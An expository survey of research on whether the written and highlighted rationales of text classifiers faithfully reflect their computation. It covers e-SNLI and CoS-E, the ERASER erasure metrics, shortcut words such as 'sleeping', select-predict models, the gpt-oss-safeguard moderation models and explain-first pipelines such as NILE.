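# Faithfulness and fluency in the written rationales of classifiers

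## Highlights, written rationales, and what makes either faithful

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute labels using millions or billions of learned numbers. Nobody can tell the reason for a label by reading those numbers, so researchers have built classifiers that also output a justification, called a *rationale*. Rationales take two main forms. A *highlight*, or extractive rationale, is a subset of the input's words, offered as evidence for the label. A *free-text rationale*, or written rationale, justifies the label in full sentences and may use words that are not in the input.

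A written rationale is easier to follow than a set of highlighted words, and it can convey more. But it can also be well written and describe something that never happened inside the classifier. Researchers have tried to find out whether making rationales more fluent makes them less faithful, or whether the two qualities are largely unrelated.

One example illustrates most of the terms in this section. In natural language inference, a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (*entailment*), rules it out (*contradiction*) or does neither (*neutral*). *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) includes an item whose premise describes a laughing child in a yellow safety swing, with a dark-haired woman standing behind her. The hypothesis is "A young mother is playing with her daughter in a swing." The correct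 label is neutral, since the woman might be an aunt or a babysitter. The written rationale is "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother."

A highlight for the same item might consist of "mother" and "daughter". Someone who already understands the task can guess why those two words matter, but the highlight doesn't explain it. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) uses this item to argue that highlights must fall short on tasks that need reasoning or outside knowledge, because no subset of the input contains the missing step. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of explanations, also describes free text as more expressive than highlights and generally more readable.

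### Whose reasons the datasets contain

The swing item began as an image caption. Bowman and colleagues took the premises of their Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI, 2015) from an existing collection of captions. According to *NILE* (2020), a later system built on the same data, crowd workers then wrote three hypotheses for each premise, one for each label, which gave about 570,000 pairs. Camburu and colleagues created the e-SNLI dataset by asking workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, why each pair had its label.

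Each worker saw the premise, the hypothesis and the correct label, highlighted the words that seemed essential, and then wrote an explanation using them. The explanation had to repeat at least half of the highlighted words, spelled the same way. It also had to contain other words, because the team believed that a correct explanation has to link the keywords. The rules for highlighting varied with the label. For neutral pairs, workers could highlight words only in the hypothesis, so the worker who explained the swing item could highlight "mother" and "daughter" but not "child" or "woman", although the written explanation uses all four.

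The 6,325 workers wrote one explanation for every training pair and three for every pair in the validation and test sets. Automatic checks blocked explanations of fewer than three tokens and copies of the premise or hypothesis. The team also searched for empty templates, such as a sentence that puts "just because" before the premise and "doesn't mean" before the hypothesis, and collected new explanations for the 11% that matched. They graded 1,000 random explanations by hand and found an error rate of 9.62%. The rate was highest for entailment pairs, at almost 20%, partly because workers often gave one reason where the pair needed several.

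Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, collected the other dataset that recurs in this research, Common Sense Explanations (CoS-E). It builds on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. One question is what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." Here too the annotators saw the correct answer, highlighted words in the question and then wrote an explanation. Each question was explained by a single annotator. Version 1.0, with three choices per question, has 7,610 training questions and 950 for validation; version 1.11, with five choices, has 9,741 and 1,221. The explanations are noisier than those in e-SNLI. In version 1.0, 58% of them contain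 the correct answer, and for some questions the annotators resorted to ruling out the wrong choices.

Rajani and colleagues asked their annotators, "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" But no model had predicted anything, and the annotators saw the correct answer from the dataset. The same holds for e-SNLI and for most of the field. Of the explanation datasets Wiegreffe and Marasović counted, over 90% came from human annotation. A network that learns to imitate such texts learns what a person would write to defend the right label. The datasets contain no information about how any classifier reached its label, and where a classifier gets an item wrong, they contain no defence of its label.

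### Faithful, plausible, fluent

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define two qualities central to this research. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people, and an explanation can have either quality without the other.

This could happen with the swing item. Camburu and colleagues cite a finding by Gururangan and colleagues that a model which sees only the hypothesis still gets 67% of SNLI's labels right, because certain words tend to go with certain labels ("friends" and "old" with neutral, "sleeping" with contradiction). Suppose that a classifier has learned to associate "young" with neutral in the same way. It labels the swing item neutral from that word alone, without using the premise, and then prints the sentence about child and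 daughter. The sentence is right about the picture, and most readers would accept it, but it is false as an account of how the classifier chose the label. The faithful rationale would be "the hypothesis contains the word *young*", which nobody would accept as a good reason.

*Fluency* is how well-formed and natural a rationale's prose is, and it is distinct from both plausibility and faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg list readability with those two as qualities that researchers tend to confuse. "Child does not imply daughter" is convincing even though it is clumsy and drops its articles, while "Playground swings are popular with young children" is fluent but justifies nothing. Fluency probably helps a rationale to convince, and so contributes to plausibility. Most experiments measure plausibility, however, and their results do not necessarily apply to fluency.

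Jacovi and Goldberg use the example of a judge to show why the difference between plausibility and faithfulness matters. The judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case, since it gives the judge unearned confidence. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise researchers not to use people's ratings of an explanation to test its faithfulness. Those ratings measure plausibility, and someone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also rule out comparison with human-written reference explanations, which reflect what a model *should* have done.

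An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that marks random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon get better at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones, even though the markings have nothing to do with how the classifier works. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore treats utility as a third quality, alongside faithfulness and plausibility.

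Perfect faithfulness is probably unrealistic. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it loses information, and a determined critic can nearly always find an input on which it misdescribes the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue for assessing faithfulness as a matter of degree, for particular models, tasks and inputs.

Confusingly, work on summarisation and on text generation from documents also uses "faithful" to describe a text that its source document supports. A rationale that described the child in the swing as crying would be unfaithful in that sense, but it might still accurately describe a classifier that had processed the premise incorrectly. From here on, "faithfulness" on its own means faithfulness to the model.

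### From definition to measurement

Nobody can directly compare a rationale with a "reasoning process", so every test of faithfulness relies on an assumption about what the comparison would show. Jacovi and Goldberg found three such assumptions in the literature, each with its own kind of test.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If so, an explanation that leads to different decisions from the model's is unfaithful. Tests of *simulatability*, a closely related idea, measure how well an observer can predict the model's outputs. The observer can be a person or another trained model. The usual score is the observer's accuracy with the model's rationale minus its accuracy without it.

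Under the prediction assumption, a model decides similarly on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. This motivates experiments with an *input edit*, a controlled change to the input made to see whether the label and the rationale change together. For example, a researcher might replace "mother" with "woman" in the swing item and read the new label and rationale.

The linearity assumption holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Jacovi and Goldberg don't necessarily endorse it, but it is what licenses the commonest test of highlights, which is to erase words and watch the prediction. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned erasure into two measures for a benchmark of seven datasets, e-SNLI and CoS-E among them. Write m(x) for the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted label on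 the full input x, r for the highlight, and x∖r for the input without the highlighted words. Then:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Suppose the classifier gives "neutral" a probability of 0.90 on the full swing item, and the probability falls to 0.35 when "mother" and "daughter" are deleted. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, a large drop, so the label did depend on those words. Suppose also that the probability is 0.80 when the classifier is given only those two words. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, so the two words almost reproduce the prediction by themselves. Either score can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness would mean that the classifier gave the label a higher probability after its supposed evidence was removed.

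On this definition a good highlight has *high* comprehensiveness and *low* sufficiency, so a highlight that suffices very well gets a small sufficiency score. Several later papers found that awkward and turned the scale round. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) reverses the difference so that higher is better, and *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) spells the reversed version out:

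S = 1 − max(0, m(x) − m(r))

With the numbers above, S is 0.90. Both papers then rescale the score against an empty input, a correction that goes back to *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020). If the classifier gives "neutral" a probability of 0.40 on an empty input, that input has S = 0.50, and the normalised score is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. The correction can make a large difference. In a dataset of personal attacks on Wikipedia, human highlights for the harmless comments were barely more informative than an empty text.

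Both conventions are still in use, so a reader has to check which one a paper follows. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), which studies models that give English explanations for inputs in other languages, reports that sufficiency for Hindi rose from 0.253 to 0.387 and takes the rise to mean that the cited words had become more self-contained. Under the original ERASER convention, the same rise would mean that they had become less self-contained.

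Many methods produce an *attribution*, a score for each input word that estimates its influence on the output, rather than a highlight. DeYoung and colleagues turn attributions into highlights by keeping the top-scoring words, for instance the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50%, and averaging the results. On their movie reviews, scores from the model's attention weights agreed better with human highlights than scores from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on altered copies of the input. But LIME had higher comprehensiveness, 0.187 against 0.129, so highlights can also be plausible without being especially faithful. The formulas require a set r of input words, so they can't be applied directly to a written rationale such as "Child does not imply daughter".

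### Which comes first, the label or the rationale

Classifiers that write rationales differ in what their labels can depend on, and this affects faithfulness more than the wording of the rationale does.

In the most common arrangement, the model produces the label before the explanation. Camburu and colleagues built a network of this kind that turns the premise and hypothesis into a single list of numbers. One part of the network computes the label from that list. Another part writes the explanation word by word from the same list, with the label as the first word, so the explanation cannot change the label. Researchers call a model that outputs both the label and a free-text rationale, as this one does, a *self-rationalising model*. A *self-explanation* is the rationale that a prompted large language model gives for its own answer, and the prompt determines whether the answer or the rationale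 comes first.

The rationale can also come before the label. In a *pipeline*, one model writes a rationale from the input, and a separate model predicts the label from the rationale alone. For the swing item, the second model would receive the sentence about child and daughter but not the premise. The label therefore has to depend on the rationale. But the pipeline doesn't explain how the first model arrived at its rationale, and Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that this model must implicitly have predicted a label before it could write a justification for one.

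Many systems generate the rationale first but are not pipelines in this strict sense. Rajani and colleagues gave their second model both the generated explanation and the original question with its choices, so it could in principle answer from the question alone. The same is true of chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, because the model still has access to the input when it answers. A rationale that precedes the label can influence it, but whether it does has to be tested experimentally.

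A separate explainer has the loosest connection to the classifier. One model classifies, and a second model, trained on human explanations, then writes a text about the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg use this arrangement as their example of explanations that are plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful. The explainer may work from only the input and the label, like a human annotator on Mechanical Turk.

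Classifiers that give written reasons are now used outside research. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two openly downloadable models for content moderation. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a developer supplies a written policy and a piece of content. The model produces a chain of thought before it decides, then returns both its conclusion and its reasoning. OpenAI wrote that its internal version, Safety Reasoner, had become a core component of its safety systems.

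This system may give a moderator two rationales, the long reasoning before the label and a short justification after it. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* advises developers to have the model decide and then justify the decision in a sentence or two. The sample output starts with the verdict, "violation", and ends with a "rationale" field that reads "Content compares a protected class to animals, which is dehumanizing." A moderation tool that displays only the final output shows the short rationale but not the long reasoning.

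According to the guide, the model can tell users why it made a decision, which is a claim of faithfulness. The evaluations in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) cover labelling accuracy, resistance to manipulation, factual errors and bias, among other things, but none of them checks the reasoning against the computation behind the label. The report warns that the chains of thought can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was given. Such language is unfaithful to a source document, but the chain of thought containing it could still be a true record of how the model went wrong. Even a chain of thought that quotes the policy perfectly could have had no effect on the label.

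## Why a sentence is harder to tie to the computation than a highlight

A highlight is a piece of the input, so anyone with access to the classifier can test it by deletion. A 20-word input has 2²⁰ possible highlights, about a million, because each word is either in or out. A researcher could test all of them on a small classifier.

Written rationales come from a far larger set. A vocabulary of 30,000 words allows 30,000¹⁵ strings of 15 words, or about 1.4 × 10⁶⁷. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but even if only one in 10⁴⁰ made sense, more than 10²⁷ would remain.

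The number of possible rationales matters less than it seems to, because researchers only need to test the one they have. A film review of 223 words has about 1.3 × 10⁶⁷ possible highlights, but testing one takes only two extra runs of the classifier. A sentence can't be tested this way, because no standard operation turns its claim into an altered input whose label would confirm or refute it.

Researchers can test a sentence in other ways, but these tests don't show whether it describes the classifier's computation. They can delete the words that the sentence mentions, but this treats the sentence as a highlight and ignores the claim that connects them. They can add the sentence to the input, but this shows how the classifier responds to text it didn't have when it chose the label. They can also use a second model to predict the label from the sentence alone. Camburu and colleagues trained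 a network to do this with the human explanations in e-SNLI, and it predicted the correct label 96.83% of the time. Those explanations fit their labels very closely, but they don't describe how any classifier works.

It is also unclear exactly what a sentence claims. Camburu and colleagues point out that "A woman is a person" correctly explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". Wiegreffe and Marasović describe this kind of underspecification as a possible drawback of free text's expressiveness. The problem gets worse when the sentence is supposed to describe a classifier. "Child does not imply daughter" might mean that the classifier compared those two words, that the label would change if the premise said "daughter", or only that a sensible person would make the comparison. A highlight is easier to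 refute because it indicates only that certain words mattered.

### What the training loss rewards

Training could in principle tie the sentence to the computation, but ordinary training doesn't. A network learns by adjusting its internal numbers to reduce a *loss*, which measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. For a self-rationalising model, the usual loss on one training item is:

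L = −log p(y | x) − λ log p(r* | x, y)

Here x is the input, y is the correct label and r* is the human rationale. The first term is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. The second is small when the model, given the input and that label, is likely to write the human rationale word for word. The number λ sets the weight of the second term.

Both terms of the loss depend only on the network's output probabilities, so two networks that produce the same probabilities have the same loss, whatever happens inside them. The second term compares the rationale with a text written by a person who never saw the network, and neither term compares it with the computation behind the label.

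Camburu and colleagues wrote their version of the loss as α times the label loss plus (1 − α) times the explanation loss. They needed the weighting because the explanation loss adds up over every word, which makes it much larger than the label loss. They tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose 0.6, equivalent to a λ of about 0.67, because it gave the best label accuracy on the validation set, without considering the quality of the explanations.

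The way Camburu and colleagues trained their network weakens the link further. The *decoder*, the part of the network that writes the explanation, starts from a label. They gave it the correct label during training and the classifier's own prediction only at test time. So whenever the classifier mislabelled a training item, the loss still pushed the decoder towards justifying the correct label instead of the one the classifier had chosen.

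The network's design also made it easy for the label and the explanation to rely on different information. Both the classifier and the decoder receive a list of numbers made up of four blocks of 4,096 each. One block encodes only the premise, one encodes only the hypothesis, and the other two compare them. The label could come mostly from the hypothesis block while the decoder drew on all four. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the loss would not have prevented it. Average label accuracy was 83.96% with explanations and 84.01% without. Camburu and colleagues took this to mean that justifications need not reduce accuracy. We would also expect this result if learning to write explanations had little effect on the labelling.

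Wiegreffe and colleagues make the same point about large models in general, which may have enough capacity to learn labelling and imitation equally well without sharing information between them. In *WT5?!*, Narang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to output labels and explanations, and in many cases it matched human performance at both. They concede that the model "could potentially just make up" an explanation that sounds reasonable.

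The loss rewards imitation even when the human explanation is worthless. Wiegreffe and Marasović found the explanation "rivers flow trough valleys", misspelling included, attached to 529 items in version 1.11 of CoS-E, and they suspect a single annotator was responsible. On those items, a model minimises the second term of the loss by reproducing that sentence exactly.

### The word "sleeping"

A shortcut can survive this kind of training. Suppose a classifier predicts contradiction whenever the hypothesis contains "sleeping", regardless of the premise. Training on SNLI would reward this shortcut because of the link between "sleeping" and contradiction mentioned earlier. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, suggest that the link arose because sleeping contradicts almost any activity, so crowd workers could use it to contradict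 most premises.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, counted 108 occurrences of "sleeping", 88% of them in examples labelled as contradictions. "Asleep" and "sleeps" were also among their ten most common give-away words for that label. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, used a larger sample, about a third of the training data, and counted 1,747 occurrences of "sleeping", 84% of them in contradictions.

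Replacing the crowd workers with language models doesn't remove the shortcut. Proebsting and Poliak had several models write new hypotheses from the original SNLI instructions. Of the hypotheses containing "sleeping", 91% of GPT-4's and 82% of Llama 2's were contradictions. Classifiers that saw only the hypothesis reached 86 to 96% accuracy on the machine-written datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI.

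Given the premise "A man is running along the beach" and the hypothesis "The man is sleeping", the shortcut classifier correctly labels the pair a contradiction. So does a second classifier that actually compares running with sleeping. The table gives invented probabilities of "contradiction" for both classifiers.

| Words that the classifier receives | Shortcut classifier | Comparing classifier |
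|---|---|---|
| The full input | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Everything except "sleeping" | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Everything except "running" | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| Everything except "running" and "sleeping" | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Only "sleeping" | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| Only "running" and "sleeping" | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Suppose the human rationale is "A person cannot sleep while running", and both networks give each of its six words a probability of 0.5. The label term is −log 0.96, or 0.04. The rationale term is −6 log 0.5, or 4.16, which a λ of 0.67 reduces to about 2.77. Both networks have a loss of 2.81, so training on this item does not favor either network.

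The highlight "sleeping" distinguishes the two classifiers. For the shortcut classifier, its sufficiency on the original ERASER definition is 0.96 − 0.96 = 0, which means that the one word fully reproduces the prediction. For the comparing classifier, it is 0.96 − 0.40 = 0.56. A developer who sees the first result learns that the premise made no difference, and can predict that the shortcut classifier will also wrongly label the premise "A child is napping in a car seat" and the hypothesis "A child is sleeping" as a contradiction. A developer who has only the sentence rationale has no warning of this error, because that sentence is true, sensible and the same for both classifiers.

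But a highlight can be just as misleading as a sentence if it isn't tested by deleting words. The e-SNLI rules required workers to mark at least one word in each sentence of a contradiction, so a human highlight here would probably contain both "running" and "sleeping". A model that had learned to imitate such highlights would also mark both words. For the shortcut classifier, the two words together have a comprehensiveness of 0.61 and a sufficiency of 0, the same scores as "sleeping" alone, because neither formula penalises an unnecessary word. Showing that "running" had no effect requires another run with only that word deleted.

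Camburu and colleagues trained two networks that saw only the hypothesis, one to predict labels and the other to write explanations. On the first 100 test items, the first got 66 labels right, while the second produced only 6.83 correct explanations, counting partial credit. They concluded that a model can't exploit artefacts in the hypothesis nearly as easily for explanations as for labels. This is good evidence that a network needs the premise to write a correct explanation, but it doesn't show that the label also depends on the premise, because the decoder can use both sentences even when the label comes from one word.

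One might expect a network that has to process the premise for the explanation to use some of the same information for the label. Wiegreffe and colleagues found signs of this in self-rationalising versions of T5, a language model, where words that mattered for the label also tended to matter for the rationale. They present this association as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The shortcut classifier might well show it too, because deleting "sleeping" would change its label and spoil its sentence.

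### What a highlight cannot express

So far the comparison has favoured highlights, partly because the shortcut happened to be a single word, but many reasons are not single words. Wiegreffe and Marasović discuss a dataset of Wikipedia comments labelled by whether they attack someone. The label "no attack" is justified by the absence of anything offensive, which a highlight cannot mark.

Neutral pairs in natural language inference pose the same difficulty. One premise in e-SNLI is "A shirtless man wearing white shorts", and the hypothesis says that a man in white shorts is running on the sidewalk. The pair is neutral because the premise doesn't mention running or a sidewalk. The human highlight marks words from the hypothesis, but "man running on the sidewalk" doesn't explain why the pair is neutral. According to Wiegreffe and Marasović, the highlights for neutral pairs were only a step towards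 the written explanations, and only the explanations justify the label. Neutral pairs make up about a third of the dataset.

The background knowledge that highlights leave out can also matter for faithfulness. Another e-SNLI premise describes a race dog running on a track, and the hypothesis places the dog in his yard. The human explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." If a classifier has learned that fact and uses it, a highlight of "track" and "yard" leaves out part of what the classifier did. The sentence would then be the more faithful rationale, but calling it that would require evidence that the classifier used the fact.

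Deleting highlighted words is a less reliable test when a text repeats itself. If "great" appears twice in a review and the highlight marks only one, deleting the marked word may not change the prediction, since the classifier can still use the other. Wiegreffe and Marasović consider such a highlight a valid justification. They therefore see comprehensiveness as a way to make faithfulness measurable, not as a requirement for every good highlight.

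The most serious objection concerns systems that were supposed to guarantee faithful highlights. In a *select-predict* model, a selector picks some words from the input, and a predictor assigns a label from those words alone. Researchers had regarded the highlight as faithful because the predictor provably received no other input. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, show how such a highlight can be faithful in this sense and still useless.

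If the selector has in effect already worked out the label, it could mark words near the beginning of the text for one label and near the end for another. The predictor could then infer the label from the position of the marks without using the meaning of any word. The selector could also mark commas for one label and full stops for another. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a *Trojan explanation*, one that carries information in a way its readers would not expect.

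They tested whether real select-predict models allow this. They trained a separate network to predict the model's decision from only the pattern of marked and unmarked positions, without the words. On IMDB film reviews, where guessing gives 50%, the network was right 69.11% of the time for one of the models. On AG News, a set of news articles with four topics, it scored between 35 and 42% for the three models they tested, against 25% for guessing. Counts of punctuation marks and capital letters in the highlighted text, together with its length, predicted decisions somewhat better than the same counts from the full text.

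The scores are modest, and in one test the pattern predicted barely better than chance. The pattern may also predict labels only because the informative words fall in different places for different labels. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that their results don't prove that the predictors used these signals, but the results do show that select-predict training doesn't rule out that possibility.

Their other failure case resembles the "sleeping" example more closely. A select-predict model wrongly labels an invented film review negative: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." "Iran" is strongly associated with negative reviews in the model's training data, and replacing it with "Hawaii" would change the label. But the selector has learned from human highlights, and people avoid giving a country's name as their reason. So it marks "disappointed",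 from which the predictor predicts "negative". Readers see an understandable mistake and miss the prejudice, just as "A person cannot sleep while running" hid the shortcut.

To remedy this, Jacovi and Goldberg propose a different order, which they call *predict-select-verify*. The classifier first labels the full text. A selector then looks for words that lead the same classifier to the same label, and a further run confirms that they do. The selector can't influence the label because the label already exists. The check shows that the marked words support the decision, but not that they are all the evidence the classifier used. "Running" and "sleeping" together would pass the check on the shortcut classifier. This kind of check is possible only because the classifier can take the highlight as input, and a free-text rationale has no direct equivalent.

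A highlight from a prompted language model can be as hard to tie to the computation as a sentence. When a user asks a language model to label a text and list the words that decided the label, the model generates the list one token at a time, as it would a sentence. Nothing restricts the list to words that affected the label, or even to words in the text. The list is a self-explanation in the format of a highlight, and every doubt about written rationales applies to it. The format still makes the list easier to test, because the user can search the text for the listed words, delete them and ask for the label again.

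### When the two goals conflict

A rationale can be both faithful and plausible, as "A person cannot sleep while running" is for the comparing classifier. The two goals conflict only when the classifier's reasons differ from those a reader would accept. For example, the shortcut classifier's faithful rationale, "The hypothesis contains the word *sleeping*", would be as unconvincing as the one about "young" in the earlier example.

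That rationale is still fluent. It is grammatical, short and easy to follow, and a language model could write it as easily as the other. In this example, faithfulness conflicts with plausibility but not with fluency. Plausibility and fluency are easy to confuse because models learn both from the same human texts. An annotator explaining a contradiction writes about running and sleeping, and would hardly ever write about word frequencies. Training on those texts therefore makes the model more likely to write the plausible sentence on every item, including the items where it is false.

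How often the conflict arises depends on how often classifiers use reasons of the wrong kind. Gururangan and colleagues divided SNLI's test items into easy ones, which a hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. They then tested three strong classifiers that received both sentences. The best scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers took the gap to mean that such classifiers rely heavily on artefacts. But 72.7% is far above the roughly one third expected from guessing, so the classifier must also have been using something better. For such a classifier, a sensible sentence will probably be accurate for some items, false for others and partly true for many, where an artefact and a real comparison both contributed to the label.

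Readability can conflict with faithfulness even when the classifier's reasons are good, though the conflict is milder. Every explanation loses some information, and a readable sentence loses most of it if the label depends on hundreds of small influences. Highlights have the same problem, since a reader learns almost nothing from one that marks nearly every word.

Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that designers shouldn't pursue plausibility at all. People sometimes explain things to persuade, but someone who asks why a classifier chose a label wants to understand the decision, and may need to find out that it was wrong. When the label is wrong, a system built to persuade works against that person. Jacovi and Goldberg compare the result to a lie, and for this reason they regard the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue. They say that if a classifier's actual steps are clear,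 users can judge for themselves whether those steps make sense.

### Credit for writing and credit for explaining

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, discusses language models that predict what people will choose, for instance between two gambles, and write accounts of why. Wang separates three claims about these models. Accuracy on new cases supports the claim that a model predicts decisions. Ratings of its accounts as coherent and plausible support the claim that it generates rationales. To claim that it *explains* decisions, researchers need evidence that the account tracks whatever produced the choice.

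Wang argues that predicting well and writing well are not enough to explain something, because a much weaker system could do both. That system would pair a predictor with a narrator that attaches suitable psychological vocabulary to each predicted choice. If such a system would pass the same tests, passing them doesn't show that anything was explained.

Wang's paper is about human decisions, but its argument extends well to a classifier's account of its own labels. A self-rationalising model trained with the usual loss may be such a predictor and narrator in one network. It gets credit as a classifier for accurate labels and as a writer when readers approve of its rationales. Whether those rationales explain the labels may be easier to test than in Wang's case, because researchers can rerun a classifier as often as they like, changing one factor and holding everything else constant. They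 can't do this with a person, who remembers the first choice.

Wang sets four conditions for the stronger claim. The researcher has to state what the account is supposed to be right about, show that a mere narrator would not have done as well, use evidence suited to the particular claim, and limit the conclusion to the setting tested. In the beach example, the claim might be that the label depends on the clash between running and sleeping. A narrator that received only the two sentences and the label could write "A person cannot sleep while running", so that sentence alone is not evidence for the claim. The evidence comes from the runs without the word "running", because their results differ between the two classifiers.

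Narang and colleagues introduced their concession about made-up explanations with the words "much like humans". Wang considers the objection behind that phrase, that it may be unfair to hold language models to a higher standard than people, who also give reasons that had little to do with their choices. In one well-known experiment, experimenters covertly swapped the outcome of a choice, and participants gave convincing reasons for an option they hadn't picked. Wang replies that psychologists don't take such reports at face value either, but treat them as data whose worth depends on how the reports came about.

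Another objection is that an explanation is whatever helps a user understand, contest or act on a decision. Wang accepts this for rationales meant to communicate, but not as grounds for the stronger scientific claim. A plausible sentence may serve a moderator well if they want to know which rule a deleted post broke, but it could mislead a developer who wants to know whether the classifier will delete harmless posts next week.

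Wang also allows for a kind of credit between credit for writing and credit for explaining, given to accounts that suggest a mechanism worth testing. "A person cannot sleep while running" deserves this credit even when the shortcut classifier produces it, because it suggests that the premise matters, and a researcher can test this by changing the premise and running the classifier again.

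## Experiments on classifiers trained to write rationales

From 2018 until the early 2020s, most experiments on written rationales used classifiers that researchers had trained themselves, usually on e-SNLI or CoS-E. *FRAME* (2022), which evaluates measures of consistency between rationales and labels, focuses on self-rationalising versions of T5, like other work of the time. Prompted language models have since largely replaced these systems because they can write rationales without further training on human explanations. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), for example, prompted models explain a prediction by editing the input so that their own label changes.

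Some researchers still train their own models to write rationales. In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) trained 402 versions of T5-Large and 302 of OLMo-7B, both open models, and tested them on 19 datasets. Larger language models would have cost too much to run at that scale. Their developers also rarely disclose the training data, so nobody could have ruled out that it included the test items.

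We therefore can't infer much about current systems from the older accuracy figures. But researchers who build a classifier can choose which text each part receives, so they were able to measure how much accuracy is lost when a label is made to depend on its rationale.

### Predicting first and explaining first

Camburu and colleagues hand-graded explanations from their predict-first network, which had a label accuracy of 83.96%. They took the first 100 test items and counted only the 80 that the network had labeled correctly, because it based each explanation on the label it had predicted. Of those explanations, 34.68% were correct.

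They then reversed the order with a pipeline that wrote the explanation before predicting the label. Label accuracy fell to 81.59%, but the share of correct explanations rose to 49.8%. A version with attention, which lets the writing network access the individual words of both sentences at every step, reached 81.71% label accuracy and 64.27% correct explanations. Camburu and colleagues concluded that explaining first lowers accuracy slightly but gives more confidence that a correct label has the right reasons behind it.

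The designs differed in more than order. Camburu and colleagues trained the predict-first network on labels and explanations together and kept the version with the best label accuracy. They trained the explain-first generator on explanations only and kept the version that best predicted the human wording. They also tried attention only in the explain-first design, where it raised the share of correct explanations by 14 points, almost as much as the 15 points gained by switching from predicting first to explaining first. So the experiment doesn't show that explaining first by itself produces better explanations.

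The grading also measured whether a sentence correctly justifies the label, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The only argument for faithfulness is the pipeline's design.

Kumar and Talukdar argue in *NILE* that this design guarantees less than it seems to. The explanations in e-SNLI often follow a template that depends on the label, so the first network can use the template to pass on the label it has implicitly predicted. Annotators tended to write "X implies Y" for entailment, "Just because X, doesn't mean Y" for neutral and "One cannot X and Y simultaneously" for contradiction. The second network could therefore recognise the template and ignore what the sentence claims about X and Y. The form of the sentence would then carry the label, much as the position of the marked words could in the Trojan explanations Jacovi and Goldberg describe.

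### One rationale for every label

Kumar and Talukdar's own system, also called NILE, writes a rationale for each of the three labels before it chooses one. They trained three copies of the language model GPT-2, one on the human explanations for each label. For the man running along the beach and the hypothesis that he is sleeping, the contradiction model can generate the rationale that nobody sleeps while running, but the entailment model has to generate a reason why a running man is asleep. Another model, the *explanation processor*, scores the three rationales. The system outputs the label with the highest score and its rationale.

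When the processor received only the rationales, the best version reached 88.11% accuracy on the SNLI test set. A comparable classifier that received only the premise and hypothesis reached 91.49%. Giving the processor both the rationales and the original sentences brought accuracy back to about 91%, but the processor could then ignore the content of the rationales. It could use a rationale's form to tell which label to check, and then check that label against the premise and hypothesis.

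To test whether the processor relied on the content of the rationales, Kumar and Talukdar replaced each one with a random rationale for the same label, taken from an item about an unrelated scene. Accuracy on the validation set fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%, so the processor can't have relied much on that content.

Kumar and Talukdar then added training examples that paired an item with a wrong rationale of the right form, and trained the processor to score the correct rationale higher. The new version had 91.3% accuracy with its own rationales and 35.3% with shuffled ones, which is close to guessing. They acknowledge that they designed the training to remove this shortcut and that the processor might have learned others.

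Erasure would have been misleading here. Without the rationales, both versions fell to 33.8%. With only the rationales, the first version still reached 69.4%, while the retrained one reached 46.1%. The first version therefore looks more faithful on a test of sufficiency, even though it made little use of what its rationales claimed. Deleting a whole sentence removes both its form and its content, so we can't tell from the result which of them mattered.

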